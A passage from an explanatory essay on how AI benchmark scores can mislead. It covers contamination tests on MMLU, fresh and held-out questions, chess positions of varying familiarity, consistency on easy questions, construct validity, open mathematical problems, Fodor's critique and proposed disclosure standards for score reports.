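A held-out set can supply the second row of the table. It rules out memorised answers as the explanation for a high score, but not practice on the same kind of question, as Chen and colleagues showed in their experiments.

A secret test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if no question leaks. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a secret test of 200 questions, and each version has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The best of the 20 will score about 57% on average, by luck alone. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the score will overstate the model's ability by about 7 points.

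*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a stricter setup for testing a small model that trains on problems it proposes itself. A separate examiner holds the exam, drops items that match programs from a list, runs every model on the same software and releases only overall results. The examiner compared the untrained model with itself on 889 items and found no differences, so later differences had to come from the models.

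The exam file was public, and the arrangement relied on the training code never opening it. That is good enough for researchers testing their own system, but not for a company that trains on much of the web. The matching would also miss a program with renamed variables, because it catches only copies that are identical apart from comments and spacing.

### Three searches for contamination

When the questions are already public, an evaluator can look for signs that a model has seen them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, March 2026) tried three ways of doing this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The first and third experiments used nine questions from each subject. The six models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old.

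In the first experiment, which didn't use the models' answers, Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for each question and flagged it if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. A flag shows that a question was easy to find online, which makes it likely that a model trained on it but doesn't prove it. They also estimated that contamination had raised scores by about 4 points, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy, the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4, so it is an assumption rather than a measurement.

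In the second experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 other questions in six subjects. One version paraphrased the questions, and another described the key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Accuracy should stay about the same if a model has learned the subject, but may fall if it relies on recognising the text. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the first version and 54.5% on the second.

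Results varied widely around this average. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points on the indirect questions, while GPT-4o gained 0.6. GPT-4o also gained 8.9 points on the plain rewordings, perhaps because it had written them. When Reddy M and Karmakar average the results by subject instead of by model, the drop is 11.5 points. Each subject has about the same number of questions, so the two averages should nearly agree, and one of the figures is probably wrong.

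The third experiment hid part of a question and asked the model to restore it. In one version, the model saw the question, the correct answer and all but one of the wrong answers, and had to supply the missing one. In the other, it had to fill in a long word missing from the question. Reddy M and Karmakar counted a question as contaminated if the model reproduced at least half of the missing answer or the exact missing word. On average, they flagged 72.5% of questions this way.

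That is much too high to take as a contamination rate. Language models learn by predicting missing text, and many gaps are easy to fill. Anyone can complete "What is the chemical ___ of water?" without having seen the question. If three of the four answers are 10, 20 and 30, the missing one is probably 40. The experiment needed a comparison with newly written questions, which would have shown how often models fill such gaps by guessing. The 14.2% of wrong answers that models restored word for word are better evidence of contamination, though some could be guesses.

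One model's results suggest a fault in the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, and never restored a missing word or answer exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to "distributed memorization", in which the model stores what a question is about but not its wording. A simpler explanation is that their software misread the model's replies.

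Contamination of MMLU is very likely, but these experiments don't show how much it raised any model's score. Rewording is the most useful of the three methods because it at least measures accuracy. It works better if the change also alters the correct answer, as the extra r in "strawberrry" did, because a memorised answer is then wrong.

### Questions written after training

A model can't have trained on questions written after its training ended, so fresh questions rule out contamination more firmly than searching the training data for copies does. But they share the main weakness of held-out sets.

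The new questions may also be harder than the old ones. An evaluator can allow for this by giving both sets to people, or to a model that is older than either. Suppose the model under test scores 85% on the old questions and 70% on the new, while people score 60% and 55%. The part of the drop that difficulty doesn't explain is

$$(85 - 70) - (60 - 55) = 10 \text{ points}.$$

This assumes that whatever makes the new questions harder for people makes them equally hard for the model, which is often doubtful. A model with web access can also look up answers published after its training, so it has to be tested on questions whose answers are unpublished.

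### Chess positions that nobody plays

Fresh questions show whether a gain extends a little beyond the benchmark. To find out where it stops, an evaluator needs tasks that become steadily less familiar while the rules stay the same. Chess is well suited to this because records of past games show which positions are common. In a study from early 2026, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, made three sets of 500 positions:

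- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- Near positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and the database didn't contain them.
- Far positions had the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Pleiss and colleagues described each chess position in text and asked for the strongest move. A chess program then measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counted as the maximum loss of 1,000.

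Play got worse with distance in every model. So did obedience to the rules, as the shares of illegal moves show:

| Model, at its lowest reasoning setting | Familiar | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence. Unfamiliar positions may be harder to play well, and no people tried them for comparison. But a bishop moves the same way in every position, so a player who has learned the rules shouldn't break them more often in unfamiliar ones.

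That is a good argument, though legality can be harder to judge on a random board. For instance, the player's king may be in check more often, which makes most moves illegal. Pleiss and colleagues suggest a further test on rare positions with the same number of legal moves as common ones. Claude's figures also include answers that the software couldn't read as moves, which made up 14.4% of its answers and nearly half of those counted as illegal. Gemini had hardly any, so its rise from 0.2% to 51.6% is the cleaner result.

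When GPT-5 went from minimal to moderate reasoning effort, its average loss per move fell from about 51 points to 12 in familiar positions and from about 846 to 299 in far ones. Pleiss and colleagues stress that the far losses were 16 times the familiar ones at minimal effort and 25 times at moderate effort, and suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. But such a ratio grows easily when the smaller number is close to zero. The improvement of almost 550 points in far positions, compared with about 40 in familiar ones, is hard to explain if reasoning mostly helps a model remember.

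The average loss of 299 is also misleading, because the losses varied almost as widely as they would if every move had either been perfect or lost the full 1,000. GPT-5 therefore probably found reasonable moves in most far positions and made illegal or disastrous ones in the rest. The leading models of late 2026, run at full effort, might do much better.

If the harness included a tool that listed the legal moves, and the model always chose from that list, the illegal moves would disappear without the model having learned anything about chess. Pleiss and colleagues propose this as a further experiment because it would separate knowing the rules from choosing good moves. Comparing runs with and without a tool helps answer this kind of question, but it doesn't detect memorisation.

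### The same easy question, many times

A model can also pass a test that it would fail on another day. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (November 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers for this inconsistency, without giving them tools. Their benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

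Questions in Humanity's First Exam are grouped into families of four, each with one original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues report how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it is right consistently across repeated tries and the variations in a family.

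The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. They averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%. All five could succeed in every family when given several tries, so they had the ability but didn't use it reliably. For some weaker models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was much larger, up to 80 points.

A high score on single tries can hide two kinds of failure. Suppose one model has a 3% chance of slipping on every question, independently each time. It will get four tries in a row right only

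$$0.97^4 \approx 88.5\%$$

of the time. Another model always fails the same 3% of questions and never fails the rest, so it gets four in a row right on 97% of questions. Both score 97% on single tries. A user can learn to avoid the second model's weak spots, but the first model might fail anywhere.

The benchmark over-represents questions that models get wrong, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 85.8% therefore doesn't measure how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the result is less relevant to people who use models only for text.

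Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions whose name Kelly and colleagues play on, has a similar bias. Its designers rejected any question that leading models could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026), which partly explains GPT-4o's first score of 2.7%.

Repeated trials are bad at detecting memorisation. A model that has memorised "three" for "strawberry" will give the same answer a hundred times in a row, so only variations on the question can expose it. However, inconsistent answers may sometimes be a sign of narrow training. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that models with extra training on a narrow set of examples often contradicted themselves when asked the same question again, while frontier models were very consistent. The pattern was similar when the researchers asked each of 20 factual questions neutrally, with a promise of reward, and with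 a threat of punishment. Twenty questions is a small sample, but a developer could easily run this check after adding a fix.

### Whether the score measures what it claims to

A benchmark score may not measure what its name suggests, even if the benchmark is free of contamination and the model's answers are perfectly consistent. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, and they check for it partly by comparing tests. Two mathematics tests should give similar rankings, and those rankings should match each other more closely than they match the rankings from a history quiz. If a mathematics test agrees just as well with the history quiz, there is no evidence that it measures mathematical ability in particular.

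Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis that appeared more widely in February 2026, applies this idea to language models. The usual method in psychology assumes that a few hidden abilities lie behind many scores:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here *x* is the list of a model's scores, *f* its hidden abilities, *L* how much each test draws on each ability, and *e* the error. Researchers estimate *L* and *f* from the scores alone. Ilić and Gignac used a similar method and found that one general factor accounted for most of the differences between models.

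Kearns suspects that this factor is mostly size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so the calculation may rediscover how many parameters each model has and present it as an ability. People have no equivalent number. Kearns therefore lets each ability depend on size:

$$f = w \log n + \varepsilon$$

where *n* is the number of parameters, *w* is how strongly each ability grows with size, and *ε* is whatever size doesn't explain.

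Kearns fitted both versions to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of questions, covering skills such as logical deduction, detecting sarcasm and counting objects. The usual version found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation that the tests shared. The new version found three sizeable factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on reasoning and common sense, and the third on keeping track of several steps. He concludes that the general factor was a proxy for model size.

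His own results cast doubt on that conclusion. Besides including size, the new version differs from the usual one by allowing for the S-shaped curve that scores follow as models grow. When Kearns made only this second change, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so including size can't have broken up the general factor. Size also explained less than half of the variation in that factor. Even a factor that follows size closely could be a real general ability, if making a model larger produces it.

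Kearns also hid one group of questions at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it from the other groups. The new version's average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single group of questions. The method can't yet reliably identify what abilities models have, but comparing tests can still help expose a benchmark-specific fix, as with Epoch's index.

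### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem has no known solution that could have leaked into a model's training data. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In November 2026 mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

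No model could have memorised these proofs or been trained on them. A model also couldn't have guessed them, the way it might guess a number on an ordinary mathematics benchmark, because every step of a long proof has to be correct. The results are therefore very strong evidence that AI systems can do mathematics beyond what people have already worked out.

Solutions to open problems are weaker evidence about how often a system can solve such problems. A company that tries a thousand open problems and solves five will announce the five. Readers also need to know how much computing the attempts took and how much people helped. A new proof may also combine known methods, as much of human mathematics does, and this makes it hard to say how far the system went beyond its training.

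The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes the round whose results came out in June. Ten mathematicians each supplied one problem from their own research, the organisers ran four AI systems on the problems without human help, and 30 mathematicians checked the answers. The best system solved six of the ten problems, and there were three that no system solved.

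That system, from ETH Zurich, had three companies' chatbots check and improve ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT without a harness came third, ahead of a Princeton system that ran mainly Gemini in a harness. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from the published literature, in subject or in the ideas needed for the proof, so they may not have been harder than the rest. Several solutions to one of the problems copied phrases from an earlier paper without citing it. This resembles the chess result, but the sample was only ten problems. The test excluded unreleased models, and the models of late 2026 are stronger than those tested.

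Success in mathematics also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, since most work has no answers that a computer can check. Kelly and colleagues write about models that miscount coffee mugs, and their introduction mentions a computer-checked proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis.

Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and programming show a milder version of the same unevenness. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Three points is a small gap on a scale where GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Astra was not weak at programming. The gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work may be larger. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models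 on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Fodor's case against benchmarks

That last result is consistent with James Fodor's argument in *Line Goes Up?* (2025) that benchmark scores are a very poor guide to what language models can do. Fodor gives three main reasons.

Benchmarks have become targets. Their questions end up in training data, and developers choose designs and training methods that raise the scores. Psychologists know this problem from IQ tests. Coaching raises a person's score but makes it a worse predictor of how they will do at other things, and developers can coach a model far more thoroughly than anyone can coach a person.

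Second, few benchmark designers have shown that their scores predict performance on useful tasks. Chess programs showed long ago that a task which requires intelligence in people need not require it in a machine, yet designers often assume that it does. Fodor cites interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work, most of whom doubted that the scores were relevant to real tasks.

Models often fail when someone changes a question in a way that shouldn't matter. In one study, changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems lowered scores by 1 to 9 points, and adding irrelevant information lowered them by as much as 65. BERT, an early language model, learned to solve a set of logic problems almost perfectly, but when researchers generated problems of the same kind by a slightly different method, its accuracy on the harder ones fell close to chance. It had learned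 statistical quirks of the way the first set was made, which a held-out set from the same source would not have revealed.

Fodor concludes that language models rely on complicated but superficial patterns and don't learn the underlying structure of problems. He expected the new reasoning models of the time to have the same limitation, because they too learn to imitate steps that usually lead to right answers.

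His criticism of benchmarks has held up well. SWE-bench Verified, for example, came to measure partly how well models remembered old repairs. But his conclusion about reasoning goes further than his evidence. If a model's failures on changed questions count as evidence, its successes must count too. Adding irrelevant information to questions lowered some models' scores by up to 65 points, but lowered the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by only 17. That is still a bad result, but one would not expect such a large improvement if reasoning training did nothing for the problem.

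The mathematics AI systems produced in 2026 is even harder to reconcile with Fodor's conclusion. Fodor objected that FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult new problems, checks only the final number, so a model might reach it by a shortcut. That objection doesn't apply to a complete proof of something nobody had proved before. Even if a sufficiently rich set of patterns could produce such a proof, as a defender of Fodor might reply, calling those patterns superficial would no longer help us predict what the model will fail to do.

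His doubts about reliability and practical work seem better supported, given the results from Kelly and colleagues and from Epoch. His remedy is to test models on deliberately altered tasks and look inside them to find out why they succeed, which is sensible whichever side is right.

### What a score report should disclose

Most of these methods are attempts to reconstruct facts that the developer already knows. Reddy M and Karmakar argue that companies should disclose whether earlier exposure to test items affected their scores, since checking for it costs little. A useful report would include more than that:

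- The exact version of the model, its reasoning effort, and the prompt, tools and harness. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness, which Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) therefore treats as part of the benchmark number.
- Any test items or close copies in the training data, how the developer searched for them, and whether the model also trained on tasks built to resemble the benchmark.
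- Who held the questions, whether they wrote them before or after training ended, and how many earlier versions of the model the developer had tried on them.
- How the designers chose the questions, especially if they kept only those that models had failed.
- The number of questions and of attempts at each, how the attempts became one score, and the margin of error.
- Scores on new questions of the same kind, on related tasks and on unrelated ones, both before and after any change that the developer credits for the gain.
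- For open problems, how many the system attempted, how much computing it used and what people contributed.

A new question distinguishes general improvement from a patch much better than a published one, as the earlier calculation with likelihood ratios showed, but only if readers know that it was new to the model and its developers. Companies may object that describing their training data would help competitors. They could instead let an outside examiner search the data for test items and similar tasks, and publish only the totals. The examiner in *The Frontier Must Grow* already releases results this way, without passing on any question or individual grade.
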